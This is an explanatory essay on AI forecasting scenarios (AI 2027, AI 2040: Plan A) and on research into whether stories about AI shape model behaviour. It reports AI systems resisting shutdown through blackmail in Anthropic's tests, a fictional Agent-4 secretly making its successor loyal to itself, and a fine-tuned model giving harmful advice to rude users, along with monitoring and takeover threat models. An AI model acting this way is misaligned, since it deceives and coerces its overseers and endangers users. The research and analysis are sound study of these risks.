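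While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median for the start of very rapid AI progress moved from 2027 to 2028. They kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year and, as Alexander admitted, because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median for the programming milestone was 2030. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one faster than about four fifths of the possibilities.

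The website had a footnote about the team's medians from the start, and Alexander subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Many people still read the title as a deadline, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". Kokotajlo had told jasmi.news that only some readers took the team to be more confident than it was. But the misunderstanding was easy to predict, because many more people see the year in a title than read a footnote.

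The difference also weakens one of Kokotajlo's arguments for dated stories, that they let people see later who was right. If 2027 ends without automated programming, that won't refute Lifland's median forecast of 2030. To judge who was right, readers will need to check the writers' probabilities as well as the plot.

### A future without accidents

A common criticism is that the plot is too smooth. Nothing from outside AI slows AI progress much, although recessions, wars and elections have often disrupted plans. A writer called Yitzi published an alternative timeline in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests together delay very rapid AI progress into the 2030s.

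The AI Futures Project replied that this could happen, and that such shocks are one reason its medians are later than 2027. Its example gives a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest a 30% chance each. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34, or 34%.

The chance of at least one shock is therefore about 66%, but the most likely single outcome is still no shocks. A crash without war or unrest, for example, has a chance of about 15%, and all three together have a chance of under 3%. Someone who must choose one story should choose the one with no shocks, even though it will probably be wrong.

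Smaller shocks might not matter much. The analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that American tariffs could add 15 to 17% to the cost of an AI data centre. The project answered that the computing power used for the largest models grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 17% increase equals about six weeks of growth.

The programmer Steve Newman made a more specific criticism. He pointed out that the team estimated the last stretch to superintelligence at about a hundred years of ordinary research, then compressed it into about one. That works only if nearly every part of the research speeds up. If 1% of the work couldn't go any faster, the whole could never go more than 100 times faster. The project endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that AI systems better than the best humans at every research task would leave no slow human steps. He agreed that a shortage of computing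 power for experiments could still be very important, though he thought better researchers might get far more out of each experiment. Nobody has such systems yet, so how much they would speed up research remains the largest open question in the forecast.

A critic on Reddit found that one of the team's two models of progress would predict AGI within a few years from almost any starting point, even a very low one. The team admitted it had built that part of the model quickly, but said the other model had influenced the team more. This counts against Alexander's claim for the supplements. The supplements let experts find mistakes, which a novel wouldn't, but for most readers the charts probably just made the story look more certain than it was.

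Max Harms, the author of *Red Heart*, doubted that a single company would lead the American race. The AI Futures Project replied that even a lead of a few months would become a big gap once AI sped up research. Its later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), takes the objection further by placing two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain.

### One path among many

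Sun also asked whether a detailed story creates an illusion of certainty, since each added event makes the whole story less likely. Kokotajlo agreed that events were extremely unlikely to happen exactly as written, but he expected reality to resemble the story broadly. He thought the best protection against the illusion was to have many scenarios, so that readers would see a branching tree of possible futures. His team offered $2,500 for good alternatives. When he spoke to Sun, about 15 people had entered the contest, and most of the entries were poor. In one entry, the Pope gives a speech and the world then moves to global governance.

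The two endings are more alike than they seem. Both include superintelligence by 2028, an economy run by robots and a treaty that AI systems negotiate for themselves. They also share the same story up to October 2027, and neither shows a world in which progress stalls or governments act early. Kokotajlo particularly wanted optimists at AI companies to write down how they expect to keep AI safe. He told Sun that the slowdown ending was, ironically, the most detailed positive vision of AI's future, because so few people had written one.

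### Whether a warning can feed the race

Kokotajlo worried more about another criticism, that AI companies would cite the scenario to raise money or point to its Chinese spies as a reason to cut corners on safety. He said this keeps him up at night a bit. His defence was that companies would find some other excuse without this one, and that people can't avoid a danger they haven't heard about. He compared himself to a passenger on a bus heading for a cliff, who would be silly to keep quiet in case the driver accelerates, when the best hope is that the driver will brake.

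The race ending is clearly a warning against racing, but the lesson of the slowdown ending is less clear. There, America can slow down without losing its lead because it has so much more computing power than China, and it finishes as the dominant country in a rich and peaceful world. A reader could reasonably conclude that America should stay far ahead and be careful at the end. The writer W. F. Twyman reached this conclusion in *The AI Agent Report 2027*, where he calls on his generation both to win the AI arms race with China and to align AI with humanity.

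Vice President JD Vance is a better test because he could act on what he read. The story also has an unnamed Vice President, who wins the 2028 election in the slowdown ending. In May 2025 Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going, and Americans could then find themselves enslaved to AI controlled by China. He also said he hoped the Pope would provide moral leadership on the technology.

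Vance's answer closely resembles the committee's dilemma. The members who vote to continue also fear that a one-sided pause would give China control of the future. In the race ending, China then offers a joint pause, an option Vance's answer leaves out. He therefore seems to have taken in the story's danger and rivalry, but not the treaty that might have helped with both.

The interview can't show that the story made Vance think this way. In February 2025, two months before the story came out, he had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. This supports Kokotajlo's view that people who want to race already have their reasons. But Vance's "I don't know" is more open than the Paris speech. The scenario may have made him a little less sure of himself, or it may have had no effect.

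### Where the sceptics agreed

In the same month as *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt new tools. Readers often treated the two works as opposites. In late 2025, writers from both sides published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* to set out what they agreed on.

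They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until something like AGI existed, and that AGI deployed in the near future would not be normal. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. They wanted companies to be more open about their work and governments to get better at following it. Both sides thought a secret burst of AI-driven research, like the one inside OpenBrain, would be bad.

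They still disagreed about how soon any of this might happen. But a minister who can't tell which side is right could use the shared list now, starting with a rule that companies must tell the government when AI begins to do most of their research. The rule would be useful in the AI 2027 scenario, where most officials learn about Agent-4 from a newspaper. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, companies would have to do little more than some paperwork to comply.

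## AI 2040: Plan A, a policy proposal written as a story

On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it recommends, unlike either ending of *AI 2027*. The story runs to about 90 pages, plus more than a dozen supplements, and describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence by a decade. In the announcement, *AI 2040*, the team calls it the least bad plan it knows of. As Hamamoto explains in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a guide for business readers, Thomas Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content. Kokotajlo supplied many of the main ideas.

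In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the text, describes the story's central device. America makes only good decisions, while every other country acts in its own interest and obstructs America whenever that serves it. The story therefore shows how America should act, but not how likely it is to act that way.

The device also separates advice from prediction. America's actions in the story are recommendations, while the responses of others and the results are predictions. The predictions can be tested only if America follows the recommendations, which the authors consider unlikely.

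Plan A is close to the kind of story Kokotajlo wanted from the Future of Life Institute's contest. Its writers don't assume that China is trustworthy or that alignment is easy, though they do assume that the American government is wise.

### From an election to a handover

In 2027 and 2028 the story stays close to the present. Companies sell better AI agents, most people keep their jobs, and Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. But AI disrupts enough professions to become the main issue in the 2028 presidential election. After a series of alarming new models, officials in Washington become convinced that they are losing control, but they still believe that if America slowed down alone, China would overtake it.

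In 2029 the new president proposes that the two countries slow down together, and China accepts. The writers spent a lot of time making this believable. China's leaders have similar fears about social disruption and AI systems escaping control. They are also losing the race, so an enforced tie is better than the result they would otherwise expect. Companies stop training new models for a while but keep running the old ones, and chip makers and the owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold. Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In the current text, each government is confident by the end of the year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Each country then sends inspectors to the other's data centres, with monitoring equipment that engineers have not yet finished developing.

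Training resumes in 2030 under a shared limit on model capability, which the two countries raise together. Companies must publish nearly all their research, so dozens of firms in many countries catch up with the leaders. Economic output grows by about 50% in 2032. The two countries agree to limit economic growth as well as AI, because unequal growth could restart their rivalry. If the American and Chinese economies began at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years.

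AI systems and robots take over most paid work. Companies pay fees for computing power and robots, and the American government shares most of the money among the country's adults as a citizen's dividend. In Alexander's account, the dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Hamamoto, who reread the text in October, gives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo from late July, adds that only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

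In 2035 AI systems match the best human experts in every field, and the countries pause there. They don't assume that these systems are trustworthy, so they keep them in guarded data centres and have AI systems from other companies monitor them. They also set vast numbers of the systems to work on alignment. Because nobody is racing, companies have little reason to adopt neuralese, the unreadable reasoning in *AI 2027*, so people can still follow the systems' reasoning.

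By about 2040, researchers trust the AI systems enough to let them control the most dangerous weapons. Political leaders still decide everyday policy, but if one of them ordered a nuclear attack for no reason, the system in charge of the missiles would refuse. Work on superintelligence then begins. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

Alexander admits on Astral Codex Ten that this last step follows so soon after the handover only for "narrative flow", so the date in the title partly reflects what makes a good ending. He thinks that if the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure the step was safe, people should give them that time.

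### Putting the steps in order

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have also proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous advances in AI, but they wrote theirs as a report. A report can list everything that countries ought to do without specifying what has to happen first. That is harder in a story, because its characters have to do one thing before another.

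AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) explains that the team wanted America and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best programmers. While writing the story, they noticed that the countries would need inspection equipment that nobody had built, so they added a crash programme at an earlier point in the story to develop it. They also changed what they wanted governments to do now.

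A story that includes cheating has to show what the cheater gains. The team calculates that if China hid 1.5% of the chips and used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This is a fairly good answer to someone who thinks that a single hidden data centre would ruin the agreement. It also implies a deadline for the pause, because fifty years would give the hidden project enough time to succeed.

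Agreements also fail. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended it, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years by Alexander's count. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the authors' own estimate that Plan A's agreement has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the second decade were as risky as the first, the chance of it surviving both would be:

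0.52 × 0.52 ≈ 0.27, or 27%.

Meanwhile, chips and software improve until a dangerous system no longer needs a giant data centre, and inspectors can't search every university basement. Alexander adds that the longer people wait for advanced AI, the longer they live with other dangers it might reduce, such as engineered pandemics. "AI 2040: Plan A" therefore proposes that the countries go as fast as they safely can. A policy paper could make the same argument, but a story writer who adds a year to the pause also has to explain how the agreement survives that year.

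### Testing a rule by writing its story

The AI Futures Project calls its method "scenario scrutiny". Someone who favours a policy tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next, and whether each person or government is doing what serves them best, given what the others are doing. If one of them could gain by acting differently, the writer has to let them do it or explain why they don't.

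One of the team's examples is liability, which Aguirre favours. The team couldn't see how a liability law passed in 2026 would affect the decision in *AI 2027* about whether to keep using Agent-4, but it accepts that liability might work against other dangers, such as criminal misuse.

The method works for smaller policies too. Suppose the Leeds trainee's professional body requires accountancy firms to employ one trainee for every ten qualified accountants. In the first year, her firm takes on four trainees. The AI system already does the bookkeeping, so the partners have them approve its queries, and they learn very little. In the second year, a software company begins selling the same service directly to small businesses. It employs nine accountants to sign the accounts, so it needs no trainees, and it charges a third less. In the third year, two of the Leeds firm's competitors split themselves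 into companies with nine accountants each. By the fourth year, the firms that still employ trainees are losing clients.

The story shows that the rule covers the number of trainees but not what they should learn, and that firms can avoid it by becoming smaller. The professional body could instead charge a levy on every set of accounts, whoever prepares it, and spend the money on courses in which people do the books by hand. It should then write the story again with the levy in place. In this version, the software company might lobby the government to let small businesses file accounts without an accountant's signature.

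The levy might be a bad idea even if the second story went well. The team treats scrutiny as a minimum standard, like asking a builder to submit drawings with a bid. It also acknowledges that a story doesn't show which steps its writer is sure of, and that people find an event more likely once they have written it out in detail.

### What the authors expect instead

The new president in the story could have chosen differently in 2029, and the authors wrote a short scenario for each of the main alternatives. Hamamoto collects their estimates from a supplement by Lifland:

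| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | America and China agree to slow down and check on each other | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | America sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra time on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | America slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
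| C | The leading company gives up part of its lead for safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Governments stop frontier development for years | No figure | No figure | No separate figure |

The authors think Plan D is the most likely and call it "atrocious". They are more sympathetic to Plan S, which some of their readers prefer, but they expect a complete shutdown to collapse within a decade or so and leave people less prepared for the race that follows.

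Lifland estimated the chances of good outcomes himself and isn't confident in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. If he is right, even an unlikely plan can be worth publishing. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by about half a point, though nobody can measure whether a story has done that. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even Plan A would carry roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

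### An America that always chooses well

Several readers objected that Plan A assumes the hardest part, which is getting political leaders to agree. Semafor wrote that the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called it "a work of fantasy" and asked which politician could possibly put such a deal together.

Friedman makes this argument most thoroughly. He says nobody can stress-test a policy while assuming the political change it depends on. This is a serious problem for the team because their own method, scenario scrutiny, involves asking whether each actor would gain by behaving differently, and Plan A exempts the American government from that question.

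Friedman also doubts that the two governments could agree on a deal. The terms that would persuade China to sign, access to American research and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that kept America far ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control. Friedman thinks AI 2040 gives each country the other's strengths, so that America can suddenly direct private industry and China can open sensitive work to foreign inspectors.

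Kokotajlo and Alexander have partial answers. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the goal was careful analysis and that people with more political skill might turn it into something persuasive. Alexander argues that governments in a crisis adopt whichever plausible plan is ready, so somebody should prepare one. He also wants voters to treat Plan A as the minimum and to ask any politician who rejects it for a plan at least as good.

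Before publication, a reader of the post on scenario scrutiny complained that leaders such as Donald Trump don't follow their country's interests. The AI Futures Project replied that a plan could rely on an irrational president if its writer argued that he would be irrational in the required way. Plan A only partly meets that standard. Frightening incidents and an election about AI could well make a president want a slowdown, but they don't explain why American governments would then get every difficult decision right for eleven years, through the elections of 2032 and 2036.

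*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* identifies a gap that would remain even if everyone meant well. The plan details how governments would track and destroy computing power, but it has no procedures for making joint decisions. Suppose that in 2033 American officials judge a new model to be just below the ceiling and Chinese officials judge it to be just above. Somebody has to decide whether the company may release it. Asking what happens next should have exposed this problem, but a writer can forget to ask at any step.

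### Who owns the companies

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wondered why the government in the story never takes over the AI companies. The candidates in 2028 compete to propose drastic measures, and a promise to seize unpopular companies would be simpler than any of their proposals. The reader noted that the Defense Production Act gives presidents some power over private industry, and doubted that America could make a deal with China about superintelligence while private companies still controlled the technology.

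AI 2040 includes something like a takeover in Plan B, in which the president gains control of a single project that combines the main American laboratories, but it doesn't pair this with a Chinese agreement. Kokotajlo's reason for avoiding it is fairly clear, since he told 80,000 Hours that he fears a future in which a few executives, or one president, control armies of brilliant AI systems. That is a good reason not to recommend nationalisation, but it doesn't make nationalisation less likely. Because America makes only good decisions in the story, we never see a president who is tempted to keep the power.

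### A slowdown with 50% growth

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, don't believe superintelligence is likely to destroy humanity, so they see no need for a slowdown. Alexander replies that even with its slowdown, Plan A has faster progress than most of them imagine. They might hope for double-digit economic growth in the 2030s and a cure for cancer by 2050, but Plan A has triple-digit growth and a cure by 2035.

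This should appeal to an accelerationist who expects superintelligence soon but underestimates its dangers. It offers less to someone who expects ordinary progress, because the promised growth depends on AI they don't believe is coming. Alexander concedes that if the 2040s bring only a few impressive inventions, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. That seems too generous to the plan, because a country that had paused training, opened its data centres to foreign inspectors and published its companies' research would have made real sacrifices to avoid a danger that never arrived.

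People who favor economic growth have also criticized the economic figures. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote that even readers who accept the technological argument may find the economic one weak, which made him wonder about the rest of the worldbuilding. Hamamoto reports that Pethokoukis also said 50% growth over five years would already be extraordinary for a rich country. At America's usual rate of about 3%, an economy takes nearly 14 years to grow by half.

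The dividend is even stranger, because paying $1 million a year to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost $270 trillion a year, about nine times what the country now produces. The authors say they are uncertain about the numbers and confident only that AI will transform the economy and let governments build enormous public funds. The story might have been better without the exact sums, since a reader who finds the dividend absurd may stop before reaching the treaty.

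People outside America receive far less, with an average dividend of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. AI 2040: Plan A calls this a concession to political reality. It therefore assumes that politics will limit how much Americans share with foreigners, but not whether they accept foreign inspectors.

### If the agreement breaks

Tom Davidson supports the general approach but worries about what the pause leaves behind. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares it to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. The agreement holds back software while companies keep adding chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If one would have taken a year in 2030, Davidson's figures imply:

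| Year the agreement breaks | Computing power, compared with 2030 | Length of the intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | One year |
| 2033 | About 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 14 hours |

"AI 2040: Plan A" proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so each can destroy the other's if it catches the other cheating. Its authors hope that retaliation would then destroy computers instead of cities.

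Davidson's main doubt is whether a government would actually destroy a rival's data centres. If China caught America cheating and destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own, and eventually the factories and robots that depend on the same arrangement. China would be wrecking most of its own economy to stop a rival that might already have copied its best software to safety. A government that took a few days to decide could be too late. Friedman adds that Canada and Mongolia might object to hosting the targets.

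Davidson would begin by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly, because adding chips later is easier than persuading countries to destroy them. He isn't sure that this is safer. He raised the problem while the scenario was still a draft, and he could work out how large the problem was because the scenario specified a number of chips for each year.

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events. In the story, America reaches an agreement with China before it seriously regulates its own companies. By late July he thought that America should regulate first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese developers rely so heavily on American progress that slowing it would slow them too. The AI Futures Project published tentative proposals along these lines on 5 August, less than four weeks after the scenario. This is awkward for a story meant to get the order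 right, though setting out the steps in order also makes the plan easier to correct.

### Talks between the real governments

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. No public evidence shows that Plan A influenced the decision.

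The talks began three years earlier than the negotiations in the story and are much more modest. A channel for incidents and a promise to keep talking don't limit what either country may build. They are closer to the crisis hotlines Friedman lists among worthwhile first steps than to anything in the 2029 chapter. Within days, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

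Plan A suggests watching in later rounds for whether America lets China check that America is keeping its promises. In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, America refuses, and the negotiations fail.

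## When AI models learn from stories about AI

Some critics said *AI 2027* should not have been published, because AI companies might train their models on it. The companies collect much of their training text from the internet, so a story that warns people about a deceitful AI system could also become an example to models of how AI systems behave. Models might learn hostile behavior from stories about hostile AI, an effect researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. Stories about good AI might have the opposite effect.

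### From a thriller to a model's behaviour

A company first trains a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and some of that text comes from thrillers. To predict what happens after a crew decides to switch off its ship's computer, the model has to learn that computers in thrillers usually respond by lying or locking a door.

In the next stage, post-training, the company teaches the model to act as a helpful assistant. The assistant behaves fairly predictably in situations that resemble this training, but nobody can write examples for every situation. Suppose the assistant is handling a factory's email and learns from a message that a rival product will replace it on Friday. If post-training included nothing similar, the model may fall back on what it learned earlier about how an AI behaves in this position, and much of that came from fiction.

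*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) provided some early evidence by estimating which training passages had contributed most to particular answers. When an early AI assistant played a misaligned AI, the most influential passages were largely science fiction about lifelike machines, many of which wanted to preserve themselves. In one answer, the assistant resisted shutdown, and the answer seemed to draw on a passage about a human's will to survive. The researchers chose only a few answers to study, and they didn't retrain the model without the passages to see whether it would behave differently.

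In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Alex Turner (2025) called for experiments and urged the leading companies to act quickly if the results confirmed the danger. A reader suggested in the comments training a finished model on gloomy documents. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that it would be more useful to mix such text into the pretraining data and see whether the effect stayed strong.

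### Four versions of one model

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and varied only the text about AI. One version used ordinary internet text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or mentioned villains such as HAL 9000, which cut about 9% of the data. Two more used the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, in which AI systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other. These documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plots.

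The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and asked it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. One question came from the part of *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 designs its successor. The model had to choose between making the new system loyal to its developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own. The researchers had written no matching documents for about a third of the questions, which came from textbooks.

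| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices | Textbook questions only | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The first and last columns cover the questions with matching documents. In the last column, the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

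The good documents clearly worked, even on questions they hadn't been written for. The evidence about bad documents is harder to interpret. A model that picked answers at random would score 50%, so 45% and 51% could partly reflect confusion. Stronger evidence comes from models trained on the bad documents only near the end of pretraining. One of these chose the misaligned action 73.5% of the time, which is hard to explain by guessing.

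After post-training, the effect of the bad documents depended on when the model had seen them. The model that had seen them throughout pretraining behaved better than the ordinary one, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for later training to correct. When the bad documents came late, the model behaved worse than the ordinary one, at about 42%.

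In an appendix, Tice and colleagues report that they also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the documents written around specific dilemmas. The researchers point out that many of the words in a story go to scenery and plot, and that a model this small may be unable to apply the lesson of a story about a raft trip to a question about sabotage.

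These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than working through a long task with real tools. The team also had only enough resources to train one copy of each version.

### The stories Anthropic wrote for Claude

Anthropic had better results with fiction. In a test it published in 2025, an AI with access to a company's email learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude 4 models often threatened to expose him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

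Anthropic used a model to write stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, with narration showing how the AI character set boundaries or stayed calm under criticism, and few involved blackmail or anything like it. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to other training documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Training experimental models on both the stories and documents about the constitution cut their blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

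It is unclear how much of Claude's original misconduct came from fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the main source was internet text portraying AI as evil. The company's technical report says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. It also describes a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. Stories about well-behaved AI could have helped fill that gap even if fiction hadn't caused the misconduct.

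Training on ethical advice was more efficient than training on stories. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas. Average misconduct across three tests, including one for blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%, with a tenth as much text as the 12,000 stories. The starting rates and tests differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a company with limited time would probably begin with the advice conversations.

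Anthropic says it has applied these methods to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail tests. The company changed several other parts of the training at the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much the stories contributed. It also warns that its tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they don't cover.

### Human characters count too

If a company removed every story about robots from its training data, human villains such as Shakespeare's Iago would remain. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether human characters can influence an AI assistant. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and responds with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful.

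Afterwards, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, it first gave safe advice, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the user insulted it. When all 6,000 stories were harmless, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the assistant mostly picked up the helpful characters' habit. A model may therefore learn less from an obvious villain than from a kind, competent character who does one terrible thing. But the training was concentrated on thousands of similar stories with hardly any plot, and a few novels among billions of other documents might have no such effect.

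Later training can also undo what a model learns from stories. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained their largest model, with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about an invented world of trading ships, where dispatchers follow a fair charter even when it costs money. They then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the highest profit pointed to the same ship. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of those decisions with ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

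Anthropic found that its improvements survived later training, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. The two results are compatible if good documents help only when the rest of the training encourages the same behaviour. That would be a serious weakness at a company whose other training rewards a model for finishing tasks by almost any means.

### What SciFi-Benchmark measures

Science fiction can also supply rules for a model to follow after training. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used an AI model to recall moments from 824 films, novels and other works in which a robot or AI makes an important decision. The model turned these into 9,056 questions, suggested better and worse decisions, and wrote rules to prevent the bad ones.

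Three people judged which decisions were acceptable, but only for 51 questions from six works. The main scores cover the 189 answers on which they all agreed:

| Whose judgement | Agreement with the three people |
|---|---|
| The AI characters in the original works | 21.2% |
| Random guesses | 52.4% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with no rules | 79.4% |
| Gemini with the single rule "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% |
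| Gemini with a revised version of Asimov's Three Laws | 95.8% |

The low score for fictional characters mainly shows that writers like stories about machines that go wrong. Most of Gemini's improvement came with a single vague sentence, and part of it may be because adding rules changed the question from whether an answer was desirable to only whether it broke the rules. Detailed rules made more difference when the researchers told Gemini to swap good and bad. Its score then fell to 23.3% without rules, but reached 92.3% with a set of rules about as long as a short novel.

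Gemini had probably been trained on most of the stories, and the test didn't require it to act. The test therefore measures whether a model can recognise a decision that people would accept. Sermanet and colleagues go further, arguing that a broadly capable AI is unlikely to make a mistake as obvious as turning people into paperclips. But a model can recognise that something is wrong and do it anyway. In Anthropic's test, models wrote that their plan could count as blackmail, then carried it out. Baines and colleagues' model still claimed to value the charter after mostly ceasing to follow it.

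### Whether post-training settles the matter

The AI Futures Project answered its critics in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written when Claude 4 was current. It argued that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does, and that post-training would matter even more as companies used more computing power for it. Claude 4's pretraining data included plenty of text about the Terminator, but the model mostly behaved like the polite assistant Anthropic had trained it to be.

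The team also discussed an Anthropic experiment with fake documents that described Claude as often cheating on its tasks. Training on them did make Claude cheat more, but ordinary post-training removed most of the effect. The team added that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and that companies could filter their data if the problem proved serious. If bad stories did make models behave worse, good stories should improve their behavior.

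A reader replied that the danger is in situations post-training doesn't cover, where a model may fall back on characters from its earlier training. Anthropic's later explanation of the blackmail supports this reader, and it concerns the same generation of models that the AI Futures Project had cited as reassuring. Anthropic's stories also support the project's point about good examples. Turner, who works at Google DeepMind, has himself called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

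The disagreement matters most for superintelligence, which would face situations that no trainer had foreseen. The AI Futures Project argues that anyone who switches on a superintelligence while hoping that it was trained on wholesome text has already failed. That is a good reason to develop more reliable methods, but a company that hasn't found them by then would still be better off having trained its model on wholesome text.

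### What a writer could do

A novelist who avoided dark stories about AI for fear of influencing models would change very little. Tice and colleagues spread about 5 billion tokens of documents about AI behaving badly through pretraining, as much text as 50,000 novels of 75,000 words. The documents raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points, but after post-training the model behaved better than the ordinary one. A smaller set added late in training did lasting harm, but even that was equivalent to about 5,000 novels. A famous story would have more influence than its length suggests, because people summarise and discuss it, but its absence would still make little difference. Avoiding dark stories would also deprive human readers of warnings, and warnings such as *WarGames* have occasionally been useful.

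Keeping a story out of the training data is less of a loss to readers. A commenter under Turner's post argued that people who write about misaligned AI should try to block the programs that collect text for AI companies, while admitting that no method is foolproof. Putting such stories behind a login would also make them harder for people to find. The companies are better placed to filter out these stories, since they can leave a story out of the training data without hiding it from anyone. They might not want to remove everything about deceptive AI, because a model trained without it would be less useful to people trying to detect such AI.

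Of the choices, writing more stories about good AI has the best evidence behind it, but novelists don't have to write them. AI wrote Anthropic's 12,000 stories, and a group called Hyperstition has curated hundreds of thousands more, some of which Tice and colleagues used. If novelists wrote them too, they would be under pressure to make every machine admirable, and people who read only those books would be poorly prepared for a machine that wasn't.

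A writer can show an AI behaving well without leaving out the danger. In many of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, the AI considers the harmful action before rejecting it. In the story about the power stations, the system could likewise realise that it would make itself harder to replace by hiding some of the reserve capacity, and report this to the engineer instead. She would still need to find someone who could run the network without the system.
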